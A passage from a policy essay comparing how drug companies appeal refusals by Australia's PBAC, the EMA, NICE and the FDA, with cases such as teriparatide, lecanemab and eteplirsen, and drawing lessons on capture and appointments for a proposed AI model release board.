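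The parliamentary committee found no compelling evidence that the deal would raise prices, but it accepted that a company might use a favourable review to launch a political campaign against PBAC. It recommended that the review cover only the disputed issues, use only the evidence PBAC had seen, and report to PBAC instead of the government.

Tony Abbott, the health minister, adopted most of this in *Statement on the Implementation of Australia's AUSFTA Commitments* (2005). He had taken advice from a working group of PBAC members and Medicines Australia representatives. Future applicants therefore helped write the rules, which still gave them little power.

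### How the review works

The current procedure, as the PBS explains it to applicants, has five steps:

1. The company has until the Friday of the seventh week after the PBAC meeting to request a review. It says which of PBAC's reasons it disputes, and pays a fee.
2. A convenor, who manages reviews but does not conduct them, selects an expert and checks for conflicts of interest. The company learns the expert's name but may not contact them directly.
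3. The reviewer studies the disputed issues, using only the information that PBAC had. If part of the dispute falls outside the reviewer's expertise, the convenor can hire a second reviewer.
4. The convenor sends the report to PBAC and the company at least seven weeks before the relevant meeting, and the company may respond in writing.
5. PBAC reconsiders the application and reports the result to the minister.

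The review returns the decision to PBAC for reconsideration, along with expert advice. The reviewer cannot overturn the refusal, and PBAC can repeat its decision after reading the report. The minister cannot list the medicine based on the reviewer's opinion either, because the law still requires a recommendation from PBAC.

Abbott's rules gave the reviewer some independence from the first decision. Nobody who had evaluated the medicine for PBAC could review it, and the applicant could not help choose the reviewer. But PBAC's members still judge their own earlier work.

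A company cannot use the review if PBAC recommends removing a medicine from the scheme, or if PBAC grants any part of the company's request. An applicant that asks for three uses and gets one must submit new material on the other two before it can qualify for review. In principle, PBAC could protect a weak refusal from review by granting something minor at the same time.

The earliest decision by either review or re-application comes at the second PBAC meeting after the refusal, about eight months later. A company that re-applies can bring new trial results, a revised economic model or a lower price. The review does not allow new information, which presumably rules out a lower price, so it is useful mainly to a company that believes PBAC misread the original evidence and does not want to change its offer.

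### Teriparatide, the first test

Eli Lilly's drug teriparatide, sold as Forteo, stimulates bone growth in people with osteoporosis. Lilly wanted a subsidy for patients with severe disease and claimed the drug worked better than alendronate, an older medicine that slows bone loss. PBAC refused four applications between June 2003 and March 2006, and Lilly then asked for a review.

PBS's *Teriparatide Independent Review* (2006) shows that the principal reviewer began work on 25 May and brought in a second expert a week later for the health economics. They finished in early September. The published report withholds both names, so outsiders cannot check the reviewers' ties to the company or the committee. Lilly had raised three issues:

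- **The comparison with alendronate.** No trial had tested the two drugs against each other in the patients for whom Lilly wanted the subsidy. Lilly instead compared each drug's results against a placebo, and relied on a subgroup of severe cases that it had picked out after the main trial ended. The reviewer called this subgroup analysis "a major deficiency" and also had concerns about the trial, which had stopped early and lost track of many patients.
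- **The biological explanation.** PBAC had said there was no evidence for a biological reason why teriparatide should work especially well in severe cases. The reviewer sided with Lilly on the theory, but found that the clinical data did not bear it out.
- **The value of avoiding a fracture.** Many spinal fractures cause no symptoms, and the reviewer could not tell whether Lilly's main cost estimate allowed for this. The reviewer blamed the company's survey, but also PBAC, which had given applicants no clear guidance on how to measure quality of life.

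The reviewer thought Lilly could fix the economic model, but that the clinical evidence behind it would still be weak. In its summary of its November meeting, *Teriparatide, solution for injection, in a 3 mL cartridge* (2006), PBAC acknowledged the findings and said they gave it "no new basis" to reconsider. It passed the criticism of its guidelines to its economics subcommittee.

That phrase would be a poor answer to a reviewer who had found a serious mistake. A review that excludes new evidence can only reinterpret the existing evidence, so PBAC could give the same reply to almost any report. The reply was reasonable here because the reviewer had agreed with PBAC on the most important point. The case therefore doesn't show how PBAC would respond to a reviewer who said it was wrong.

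Lilly accepted that the process had been transparent and appropriate but doubted that a review was always the best way to resolve a dispute over limited data. It went back to re-applying for listing.

| PBAC meeting | What Lilly asked for or changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | Use after older bone drugs had failed | Refused |
| March 2004 | The same place in treatment | Refused |
| July 2005 | Use in patients with severe spinal fractures | Refused |
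| March 2006 | Use after a severe fracture despite six months on older drugs | Refused |
| November 2006 | Independent review, with no new evidence | Refusal stands |
| July 2007 | New statistical analysis, a further trial and a revised patient group | Refused |
| November 2008 | Substantial price cut, with more trial data and small changes to the model | Recommended for severe established osteoporosis |

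The fifth application added a trial that directly compared the two drugs in 428 patients whose osteoporosis was due to steroid treatment. PBAC agreed that teriparatide had worked better in those patients but still saw no statistically significant difference in the wider group. Its *Public Summary Document* (2007) attributes the refusal to continuing doubts about both benefit and cost. Lilly pointed out in its published comment that Australia was one of the few countries that did not subsidise the drug for severe cases.

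The sixth application succeeded, although the main trials had not changed. About 5 per cent of patients on teriparatide had new spinal fractures, against 14.3 per cent on placebo. The figures for alendronate were 8 per cent and 15 per cent. Together, these results suggest that teriparatide patients had 0.66 times the fracture risk of alendronate patients (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.12), so the true effect could be anywhere from a 62 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase.

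PBAC's *Teriparatide, solution for injection, in a 3 mL cartridge* (2008) identifies the price cut as the most significant change since the last refusal. Lilly put the cost at less than A$15,000 per QALY. When PBAC assumed that only 30 per cent of spinal fractures caused symptoms, the figure rose to between A$45,000 and A$75,000. PBAC accepted this because these patients had few alternatives. It also required patients to have had a new fracture with symptoms while on an older drug, a stricter condition than Lilly had proposed.

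In 2008, PBAC accepted a clinical comparison that it had found too weak in 2007. Lilly's persistence could explain the change, but so could the price cut, since a benefit too uncertain to buy at one price can be worth buying at a lower one. The size of the cut would help to judge between these explanations, but it is confidential.

### How many reviews there have been

The review of teriparatide appears to be the only one with a public record from request to result, and it did not lead to a reversal. The government's PBS overview of the mechanism does not give a total, so there may have been others. A PBS page updated in May 2024 still listed independent review as an option.

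Harvey predicted that companies would exploit the review vigorously, but so far there is no visible sign that they have. The government may have been right to be confident, or the narrow design that critics helped to secure may have made the review unattractive to companies. A stronger appeal could have had the effects the critics feared. The threat of a review might also have influenced PBAC, as Shavell's work on appeals would predict, but PBAC can dismiss the reviewer's report and so has little reason to fear a review.

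### What happens when companies apply again

Re-application has no such limits. PBS's *PBAC Outcomes* says that companies may lodge a new or revised submission after any earlier decision. The best data on the outcomes of submissions come from Lybrand and Wonder's *Analysis of PBAC submissions and outcomes for medicines (2010–2018)* (2020), which examined 781 submissions between March 2010 and March 2018. Many covered several groups of patients, so PBAC made 1,074 separate decisions. It recommended 48 per cent, rejected 40 per cent and deferred 10 per cent, with no outcome for the rest. The recommendation rate varied from year to year, rising from 32 per cent in 2012 to 64 per cent in 2013.

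Companies made an average of 1.70 attempts for each recommendation, and a few medicines took five. The average was 1.38 when a company claimed only that its medicine was no worse than an existing one and should cost no more, and 2.35 when it claimed that a better medicine deserved a higher price. The second kind of claim is harder to prove and worth more to the company, which helps explain the extra attempts. Sean Lybrand worked for Amgen, a drug company with medicines before PBAC, and Michael Wonder was a consultant, but anyone can check their counts against the public records.

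These averages don't show how likely a second or third attempt is to succeed, because they count only medicines that were eventually recommended and leave out those whose makers gave up after a refusal. Estimating that likelihood would require following every refused medicine, including those whose makers withdrew. The averages also can't show whether repeated attempts alone improve the chance of a recommendation, as they do in the arithmetic of repeated attempts with an unchanged model, because drug companies usually change something before they return.

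More recent figures look similar. Maestro Database's *Outcomes from the March 2021 PBAC meeting* (2021) counts 62 outcomes at one meeting, of which 53 per cent were recommendations and 39 per cent were rejections. These figures also lack a breakdown by attempt, and rates for single meetings depend heavily on the mix of applications, so a meeting with many simple requests will have a high recommendation rate even if the committee is as strict as ever.

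### Price cuts, new evidence and pressure

When PBAC recommends a medicine it had previously refused, the reason could be a lower price, better evidence or lobbying. Price cuts are the easiest to find in the records. Maestro Database's *Recommendations made by the PBAC* (2022) links 14 outcomes of the November 2022 meeting to a price reduction that the company had offered or PBAC had sought. In March 2025, PBAC (2025) said that bulevirtide would be good value after "a further substantial price reduction", so the company knew what a successful re-application would need. In such cases, PBAC gets a lower price in return for changing its answer, which benefits taxpayers.

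The effect of new evidence is harder to isolate, because companies tend to present it together with a price cut, as Lilly did in 2008. The effect of pressure is harder still to isolate, because many medicines have a secret price below their public list price, and PBAC agrees the wording of its public summaries with the company. In Lybrand and Wonder's table of accepted cost-effectiveness figures, the largest group is medicines with no available figure. None of the reported figures exceeded A$75,000 per QALY, which is evidence against a general collapse of standards, but the medicines without a figure could still include a concession to a lobbying campaign.

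PBAC's practice of naming what has changed since the last refusal would be worth copying. With each decision on a re-application, a release board could publish whether the developer had changed the model, its safeguards, the proposed group of users or only the argument for release. If the board often approved re-applications in which only the argument had changed, outsiders would have reason to check whether it had been pressured.

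The restriction on who may receive teriparatide resembles releasing a model only to selected users. A developer could offer tighter limits each time it applies, much as Lilly offered narrower groups of patients, and a board should then ask whether the limits will hold after launch. Price has no good equivalent in a release decision, since a developer cannot make a dangerous model safe by selling it cheaply.

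### Industry's demand for a stronger appeal

In June 2023, Medicines Australia asked the government to expand the independent review or consider "an independent appeals process". It did so in *A Healthcare System for the 21st Century* (2023), its submission to an official inquiry into how Australia assesses medicines. The submission also proposed independent price negotiation. Industry probably would not have asked for a broader review or an appeals process if the existing review already gave it what it wanted.

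Companies also reasonably argue that the present system refuses too many medicines. *Australia's PBS listing crisis* (Koehn, 2026) reports a figure cited by Pfizer that Australia subsidised only 44 per cent of the medicines it registered between 2016 and 2021, against 80 per cent in the United Kingdom and 96 per cent in Japan. The comparison comes from industry sources and does not show how many of the unsubsidised medicines were worth their price. Still, when Pfizer abandoned talks over its breast cancer drug tucatinib, about 300 women were left without a subsidised supply.

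Some of these disputes were about price, and a better appeal would not have resolved them. In July 2025, PBAC accepted that Lilly's diabetes drug tirzepatide worked, but not that it was worth what Lilly was asking. PBAC recommended the drug for subsidy in March 2026, on the fourth attempt. Within two hours of the news, Lilly said it would not go ahead because it considered the government's price conditions unviable.

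Drug companies can apply pressure by refusing to supply a medicine, and no rule about appeals can prevent that. They can also cite American policy, which seeks to cap prices in the United States at the lowest level in comparable countries, so accepting a low Australian price could lower their American prices too. Lilly denied that this policy influenced its decision on tirzepatide. A frontier AI developer could likewise threaten to keep a model out of a country whose board was too strict.

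The inquiry delivered 50 recommendations in 2024. In April 2026, according to Koehn, the government was still considering the final advice on how to carry them out, though Mark Butler, the health minister, had confirmed in September 2025 that some work was under way. That work began with a review of PBAC's guidelines. The first two matters under review were technical, and changing them would not create a new appeal. They were the choice of comparator (the treatment against which PBAC judges a new medicine) and the discount rate, which reduces the value of health benefits that arrive years later.

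Changes to the choice of comparator and the discount rate could matter more to companies than an appeal would. A more expensive comparator makes a high price easier to justify, and a lower discount rate makes preventive medicines look like better value. Medicines Australia had asked for both changes, which would affect every later application without overturning any PBAC decision. The changes may also be justified. Medicines Australia says other countries already use lower discount rates.

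### Did commercial interests prevail?

Industry used a trade negotiation to obtain a legal right to independent review, which patients and taxpayers lack. As far as the public record shows, the review has not led to any listings. However, because only refused applicants can request it, the review could never expose a wrongful recommendation to list a medicine.

Re-application has brought companies many more successes than independent review, but the case of teriparatide suggests that they often have to cut their prices to succeed. Lilly tried a narrower group of patients, an independent review and a new statistical method, and failed each time. It succeeded after it cut its price. This looks more like bargaining than capture, but because prices are secret, we can't rule out that some companies conceded less than they should have.

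The strongest evidence of commercial influence is the change in PBAC's membership in 2001. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a clear account of the public interest, which exists here because the law requires PBAC to weigh effectiveness against cost. Henry's account of the complaints and the government's remark about the old committee also provide some evidence of industry action. But the test also requires a shift in decisions, which has not been shown. The new committee refused teriparatide five times, which would be unlikely if industry controlled it, though a single drug can't show how the committee treated hundreds of others.

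The minister could not legally overrule PBAC on a medicine but could replace its members. A release board with a binding veto would have the same weakness if the developer's chief executive, or a minister who wanted faster launches, could dissolve it and choose the new members.

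## Appeals by drug companies in Europe, England and the United States

Drug companies have won more from appeals in Europe, England and the United States than the public record shows for Australia's independent review. These wins do not prove capture, because an agency can reverse a refusal for other reasons. It may have corrected an error, in which case the record should show a specific mistake. It may have accepted the product on narrower terms, which will appear in the approved use. Pressure is a more likely explanation when neither the evidence nor the terms changed, although two honest reviewers can read the same data differently.

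### Re-examination at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for sale across the European Union. Its committee for human medicines, whose members come from the national regulators, gives an opinion, and the European Commission takes the final decision. EMA's *Procedural advice on the re-examination of CHMP opinions* (2009) is obsolete as guidance, but it quotes the regulation that lets a company ask for a re-examination. The procedure has five steps:

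1. The company gives notice within 15 days of receiving the opinion and sends its detailed grounds within 60 days of receiving it.
2. The committee appoints a new rapporteur, the member who leads the assessment.
3. If the company asks for outside specialists, the committee consults them, but it writes the questions they answer.
4. The company may put its case to the committee in person.
5. The committee adopts a final opinion, with reasons, within 60 days of receiving the grounds.

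Only the company can start this process, whose stated purpose is to protect applicants' rights. The committee may re-examine only the points the company raises, so it cannot reconsider a danger the company leaves out. It may use only scientific data that existed when it gave its first opinion.

The committee's rules call for "best endeavours" to make the new examination independent of the first. When EMA consulted on the procedure, the industry federation EFPIA asked it to replace the second rapporteur as well as the first, and EMA agreed. But the committee's other members stay and vote again on their own opinion, so re-examination is only partly a second-stage review.

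Re-examination is quick. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026) found in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* that re-examinations of refused medicines took 112 days on average, within the 120 that the rules allow. The first assessments of the same medicines had averaged 523 days, largely because companies took long pauses to answer questions, which a re-examination does not allow. The details of the procedure may change under a revised EU medicines law, which should apply from late 2028 according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

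### How often European refusals fall

Between 2009 and 2013, about a quarter of the new medicines that the EU's medicines committee (CHMP) first refused won approval after re-examination, most of them for a changed use. Results vary a lot from year to year because the numbers are small. Pink Sheet's *Zero Success For Companies Appealing Negative CHMP Opinions In EU Last Year* describes a year in which companies lost all five appeals they completed.

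Pennings and colleagues, who work for a regulatory consultancy, studied 16 new medicines that the committee refused between 2021 and 2025. Twelve of the companies sought re-examination. Five of them withdrew before it finished, and seven received a second refusal. These figures don't show how often re-examination succeeds, because the study included only medicines that remained unauthorised and so left out every success.

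At least four appeals succeeded for medicines first refused in those years: adagrasib for lung cancer, lecanemab and donanemab for Alzheimer's disease, and belumosudil for a complication of transplants. Adding them to the 12 failures gives a success rate of at least 25 per cent. Official summaries make such counts harder than they should be. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* records belumosudil's refusal and its reversal in January 2026 without explaining what changed, and lists donanemab among the year's positive opinions without mentioning the committee's refusal a few months earlier.

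### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab, made by the Japanese company Eisai, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Its main trial followed about 1,800 people with early disease for 18 months. On an 18-point scale, patients on the drug worsened by 0.45 points less than patients on placebo. Some patients on the drug also developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, which is occasionally fatal. In July 2024 the committee decided the benefit was too small to justify the risk.

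In November 2024 it changed its answer, but only for people with no more than one copy of a gene variant called ApoE4. In the trial, swelling had affected about 33 per cent of treated patients with two copies, 11 per cent of those with one and 5 per cent of those with none. Excluding patients with two copies reduced the rate of swelling from 12.6 to 8.9 per cent, and the remaining patients still benefited. The approval also requires brain scans before and during treatment, and a controlled access programme.

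Eisai did not need a new trial for this. The ban on new data does not stop a company from proposing a narrower use of the old data. Selecting a favourable subgroup after a trial is often a way to rescue a failed drug, as the reviewer of teriparatide complained in Australia. Eisai's subgroup was more credible because researchers already knew that ApoE4 raised the risk of swelling with drugs of this type.

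The record therefore suggests that the EMA committee reversed its refusal because the new terms were narrower. Pressure may have played some part, since patient groups had campaigned against the refusal and the United States had already approved the drug. But the British medicines regulator had independently chosen the same genetic limit in August 2024, three months before the committee did.

The committee also reversed its decision on donanemab, Eli Lilly's rival drug. It refused the drug in March 2025 because of the risk of fatal brain swelling and bleeding, then recommended it in July for people with no more than one copy of ApoE4. The approved schedule raises the dose in steps. In a Lilly trial, a more gradual schedule of this kind had reduced the share of patients with swelling from 24 to 14 per cent over 24 weeks. Narrower and safer terms are again the best explanation for the reversal.

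In both cases, if the data already supported a narrower use, the committee could have recommended that use the first time. A company that can narrow its request on appeal has little reason to start with a modest one, since a failed broad request delays it by only about four months. An AI developer that asked for a full public release would have the same fallback. A first-stage body can remove most of this advantage by considering every narrower release before it refuses.

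After the appeal on lecanemab, the Commission asked the committee in January 2025 whether safety information that had emerged since November changed its opinion. The committee said no, and the Commission authorised the drug in April. So the bar on new data during the appeal did not keep new evidence of danger out of the final decision.

### Who can appeal at NICE

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for. Like the Australian committee, it weighs benefit against cost. But many more people can challenge its decisions. Under NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023), an appeal can come from:

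- the company;
- national groups for patients and carers;
- professional bodies;
- health service organisations that buy care;
- the health department or the Welsh Government.

An appellant to NICE must have taken part in the appraisal as a "consultee". Consultees can include health service bodies, which could appeal because a recommendation was too generous. Nobody can appeal for that reason in the Australian or EMA procedures. Other participants, called "commentators", have no right of appeal. They normally include the makers of competing treatments, so a rival cannot use an appeal to delay a launch. The range of possible appellants is a little misleading, though, because some patient groups take money from drug companies and may want the same result as the company.

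An appellant can argue only that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable in light of the evidence. Unreasonable here means "obviously and unarguably wrong" or illogical, so disagreeing with the committee's judgement is not enough.

Appellants have 15 working days after NICE issues its final draft guidance, though NICE has since consulted on changing this period (*Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals*). A NICE non-executive director then screens each point of appeal and rejects any that fall outside the permitted grounds or that nobody could reasonably argue. This gives NICE some control over which complaints against it go ahead. However, NICE must give reasons and publish the correspondence even when it rejects the whole appeal, and the appellant can challenge the rejection in court.

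Appeals that survive go to a panel of five:

- a chair from the health service or from among patients and carers;
- a non-executive director of NICE who did not screen the appeal;
- a health service representative;
- a representative of the life sciences industry;
- a lay representative.

NICE's *Appeal panel membership* confirms that four of the five panel members are independent of NICE and that none can have worked on the guidance. The health secretary approves the pool they come from. If one member drops out at short notice and the parties agree, the panel can sit with four, who must include the industry representative but need not include NICE's own director.

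The industry member of a NICE appeal panel has one vote in five, so cannot decide a case alone. This member knows how companies build a submission, and NICE screens members for conflicts of interest. But no seat is reserved for someone whose job is to protect the health budget, although overspending is one of the errors an appeal could correct. A release board with a seat for the AI industry would also need at least one for the people a release could harm.

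### What happens when a NICE appeal succeeds

The panel usually hears cases in public and aims to hear them within eight weeks of the appeal. Only its members may question the two sides. The panel cannot accept new evidence or a new analysis of existing evidence, so Eisai's European argument about a subgroup would probably have failed here unless Eisai had made it at the first stage. A company with new data must instead ask NICE to review the guidance. NICE also has a separate route for new price offers, and an appeal against the result can concern only that offer. These rules prevent companies from using an appeal to renegotiate.

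If the panel upholds an appeal, it usually sends the guidance back to the original committee, which reconsiders the points at issue and writes new guidance. The new guidance may contain the same recommendation. For small defects, the panel can ask for changes to the text without another committee meeting. Consultees may then appeal against the revised guidance, but they cannot repeat a failed point about a part that has not changed. After that, they can only go to the High Court, and must do so within three months.

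NICE's guide gives no success rate for appeals, but anyone could compile one from the appeal decisions NICE publishes. A better measure of capture would be how many recommendations changed after an appeal, because an upheld appeal may mean only that the committee has to explain itself better.

### Eisai and the working model

In 2006 NICE restricted donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug that Eisai sold with Pfizer, to patients with moderate disease, so people in the mild stage could no longer expect publicly funded treatment. The decision relied on a spreadsheet model, built by academics, that estimated the drug's cost per QALY. NICE gave the companies a read-only copy, which let them see the formulas and results but not change an assumption and rerun the model.

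Eisai appealed within NICE and lost, then went to court. NICE argued that the companies had enough information to comment, and that releasing a working version of the model would take time and raise confidentiality problems. The High Court accepted this in 2007, although it found that part of the guidance discriminated against some patients, including people with learning disabilities. In May 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to hand over the working version, because a company could not properly test the model's reliability without running it.

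The 2008 ruling clearly corrected an error in NICE's procedure, but the court did not say that donepezil was good value. NICE released the model, took comments on it and at first kept the restriction. It did not recommend the drug for mild disease, as Eisai wanted, until 2011, almost three years after the ruling. By then it had carried out a new appraisal with newer evidence.

The same principle should apply to a release board that relies on a calculation of risk and benefit. The applicant and any objector with standing should be able to run the calculation with different assumptions. The test questions could still stay secret. In AI, unlike in the Eisai case, the company usually holds the working version and the reviewers get the summary.

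### Dispute resolution at the FDA

In the United States, the FDA both assesses a drug and decides whether a company may sell it. A review division usually makes the first decision. A company that disagrees can appeal to an official above that division under the FDA's guidance *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2019). If it loses, it can appeal to the next level. For biological products, FDA procedures list the officials who can decide an appeal, from a deputy office director up to the director of the centre that handles those products. Pelham, reporting on a 2015 draft of the guidance, described a final appeal to the commissioner's office.

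The FDA official hearing an appeal aims to answer within 30 days, but can take longer if the agency needs more information. The official may consult outside experts or an advisory committee, a panel that gives the FDA non-binding advice in public. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, says only companies can use the procedure. Under FDA regulations, the official works from the existing file. If the company brings new information, the case goes back to the lower level.

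The FDA's internal appeal is a stronger remedy than Australia's or England's, because a superior can overrule the division that reviewed the drug. It is also less independent, because everyone involved works for the FDA and the deciding official may have supervised the first review. A refused company can also seek a formal hearing and then go to court. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the FDA had wrongly denied a hearing to Vanda, which wanted to sell its sleep drug Hetlioz for jet lag. The ruling gave Vanda another chance to argue for approval.

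The success rate of FDA appeals is hard to establish. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* explains that the agency must publish its scientific reviews 30 days after it approves a novel drug. For most of the appeal procedure's history, it did not routinely publish its refusal letters, so an appeal that led to approval could become public while a failed one remained unpublished.

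A 1997 law created an external panel to hear appeals about medical devices. Manufacturers had used it three times when *Left to Their Own Devices* examined it. The first case was Intergel, a solution that surgeons applied after gynaecological operations to prevent scar tissue. An advisory committee voted against it in 2000, citing more infections and a doubtful benefit, and the FDA refused it. In 2001 the external panel voted in favour, after the company had narrowed the proposed use and added a safety study in animals. The FDA then approved it, but the manufacturer withdrew it in 2003 after reports of complications. The narrower use explains the panel's vote at least in part, though it did not make the product safe enough to keep on sale. The panel was more independent than the FDA's internal appeal, but its independence did not prevent a bad result.

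### Eteplirsen and the official who overruled her reviewers

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Patients make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen is designed to restore some dystrophin in about 13 per cent of them. The main clinical study had only 12 boys. In a later study, average dystrophin rose from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of the normal level after 48 weeks, and the FDA's reviewers doubted that such a small increase would help anyone.

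In April 2016 an FDA advisory committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that Sarepta had not shown its drug to be effective. Families had filled the hearing and pleaded for approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway. She used accelerated approval, which lets the FDA accept an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, on condition that the company confirms the benefit later.

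Ellis Unger, who led the office that had reviewed the drug, then appealed internally through the FDA's procedure for scientific disputes among staff. He argued that the evidence fell short of the legal standard and that approval would give patients false hope. He also reported that Woodcock had talked about Sarepta's need for capital and its share price movements. A review board under the acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio, examined the dispute, and Borio largely sided with Unger. But the commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to Woodcock's judgement and authority, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

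No specific error came to light, and the terms did not become narrower. Woodcock's argument that the law allows flexibility for a fatal disease with few treatments was defensible. But the campaign and the discussion of Sarepta's finances make pressure a more plausible explanation here than for the European Alzheimer's drugs. Pressure is still not proven, because the evidence that failed to convince her staff may have sincerely convinced Woodcock. In 2018 EMA's committee refused eteplirsen and confirmed its refusal on re-examination. Sarepta missed the 2021 deadline for the trial meant to confirm a benefit.

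Unger had read all the data and had no product to sell, which made him the kind of objector an AI release board needs. His appeal failed because the commissioner deferred to the official whose decision Unger was disputing. A reviewer at an AI board who objects to a release should be able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab was an earlier Alzheimer's drug that removed amyloid. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped both main trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After looking at more data, Biogen argued that patients on a high dose had benefited in one of the trials. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

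The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, and three members of the advisory committee resigned. The agency had not formally refused the drug, so there was no appeal. It had switched to accelerated approval based on the removal of amyloid, a basis it had told the advisers it was not using, and it did not consult them again.

Two committees of the House of Representatives investigated, and their staff published a report in December 2022. It called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and made several findings:

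- FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year, and the agency did not keep proper records of all of them.
- The two sides wrote a joint briefing document for the advisers that did not adequately present the doubts of the FDA's own statisticians.
- The agency had reviewed the drug for nine months under the ordinary standard, then changed to accelerated approval in about three weeks.
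- The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had tested only people in the early stages.

The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the science and that an internal review had found its contacts with Biogen appropriate. The theory behind the approval has since gained some support, because lecanemab and donanemab both remove amyloid and slow decline a little, but their results don't show that aducanumab worked.

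The EMA's committee refused the drug in December 2021. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* explains that the committee reviewed the same two trials but objected to inconsistent results from analyses done after the fact, the risk of brain swelling and bleeding, and weak evidence that removing amyloid helped patients. Biogen withdrew its European application during re-examination. In the United States, the FDA narrowed the label a month after approval, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, later paid for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, saying it wanted to spend the money elsewhere and had no new safety or efficacy concerns.

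Of the three explanations, the record best supports commercial influence, though mostly through collaboration rather than open pressure. The report showed no evidence of a bribe. Staff who worked closely with a company could have come to share its view of the data, which would be cultural capture. The embedded assessors whom AI companies have promised will have even more contact with developers than the FDA's staff had with Biogen. With a complete log of those contacts, a second-stage board could at least see how the first opinion was formed.

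### Reversals under pressure in 2025 and 2026

Some recent reversals bypassed the formal appeals process. Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne. In 2024 a senior FDA official, Peter Marks, overruled his reviewers to extend its approval to patients who could no longer walk. Two of those patients later died of liver failure. On 18 July 2025 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments. The company refused, then agreed three days later.

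On 28 July the agency said that shipments could resume for patients who could still walk, having concluded that the drug had not caused the recent death of a boy in Brazil. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge, resigned the next day after a campaign against him by the political activist Laura Loomer, and returned within two weeks. Patients' families had also protested against the halt.

All three explanations have some support here. The finding on the Brazilian death resolved a specific question, and there was public political pressure. But in November 2025 the FDA partly reversed Marks's decision by limiting Elevidys to patients who can walk and adding a black-box warning about liver injury.

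The FDA refused elamipretide, a drug for the rare disease Barth syndrome, in May 2025 but indicated that an improvement in muscle strength might support accelerated approval. The company re-applied, families and members of Congress campaigned for the drug, and the FDA granted accelerated approval in September based on muscle strength. The company had to accept this different legal route and a duty to confirm the benefit, so the changed terms explain at least part of the result, though the campaign may explain the speed.

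In England, pressure changed the standard that NICE applies. NICE had normally accepted a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Several drug companies cancelled or paused British investments in 2025, and the United States threatened tariffs on medicines. In December 2025 the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal that spared British medicines from those tariffs. There was a respectable case for an increase, since the range had stayed the same for two decades while prices rose, but the government made the change as part of a trade deal. The new range will affect far more decisions than any appeal, and appeal panels cannot correct it because they consider only whether NICE applied its standard reasonably.

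### The procedures compared

Under each procedure, a refused company can get a second decision, but only from people with some connection to the first. EMA's committee votes again on its own opinion. NICE's mostly external panel has to return the case to the committee that made the mistake, and FDA appeals go to the reviewers' superiors. The FDA's device panel comes closest to providing a fresh outside opinion, but the agency still makes the decision.

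| Procedure | Who has standing? | Is new evidence allowed? | Remedy | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA re-examination | The company | No new data, but the company can propose a narrower use | A new opinion from the same committee | About 25% of refused new medicines, 2009–2013; at least 25% of re-examinations after refusals in 2021–2025 |
| NICE appeal | The company, patient groups, professional and health service bodies, and government | No, and no new analysis either | Usually remand to the original committee | None given in NICE's guide |
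| FDA dispute resolution | The company | No; new information goes back to the lower level | A superior can overrule the division | No reliable figure, partly because failed appeals often stayed secret |
| FDA external device panel | The manufacturer | The panel considered some for Intergel | Advice to the FDA | At least one reversal in its first three cases |

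## Choosing and paying the reviewers

A release board could recruit outsiders to avoid the ties that weaken most drug appeals. But whoever chooses them, pays them and decides when they leave could use any of those powers to influence a review.

### Appointment, terms and removal

An official who can appoint anyone to a review board can favour industry, as doctors accused Australia's government of doing in its 2001 appointments to the Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC). To limit the official's choice, several bodies, such as a national academy of science, an association of computer security professionals and a consumer group, could each nominate candidates, and the official would have to choose from those nominees. If those bodies took money from AI companies, the companies could influence the nominations instead.

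Staggered terms make it slower to take over a board through appointments. Suppose a board has eight members on four-year terms, with two seats falling vacant each year. A new minister, or a new chief executive if the board is run by a company, would need three rounds of appointments to choose a majority, which takes at least two years. The terms should not be renewable, so that no member is influenced by the hope of reappointment. The board would lose experienced people, though knowledge of how to test AI models goes out of date quickly.

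The charter should also list the grounds for removal, such as incapacity, repeated absence, a breach of confidentiality or an undisclosed conflict of interest. It should forbid removing members for how they vote, as the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board does. Someone other than the appointing official, perhaps a retired judge, should decide whether the grounds are met, since an official who wants to remove a member can usually find a pretext, such as a missed meeting.

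### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

On 9 June 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. The CDC director makes the final decision, but insurers generally have to cover the vaccines the committee recommends.

Kennedy said he was removing industry influence. He had called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He had also said that 97 per cent of its members had conflicts of interest. *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, a study published two months after the dismissal, traces that figure to a congressional report from 2000 on a single vaccine.

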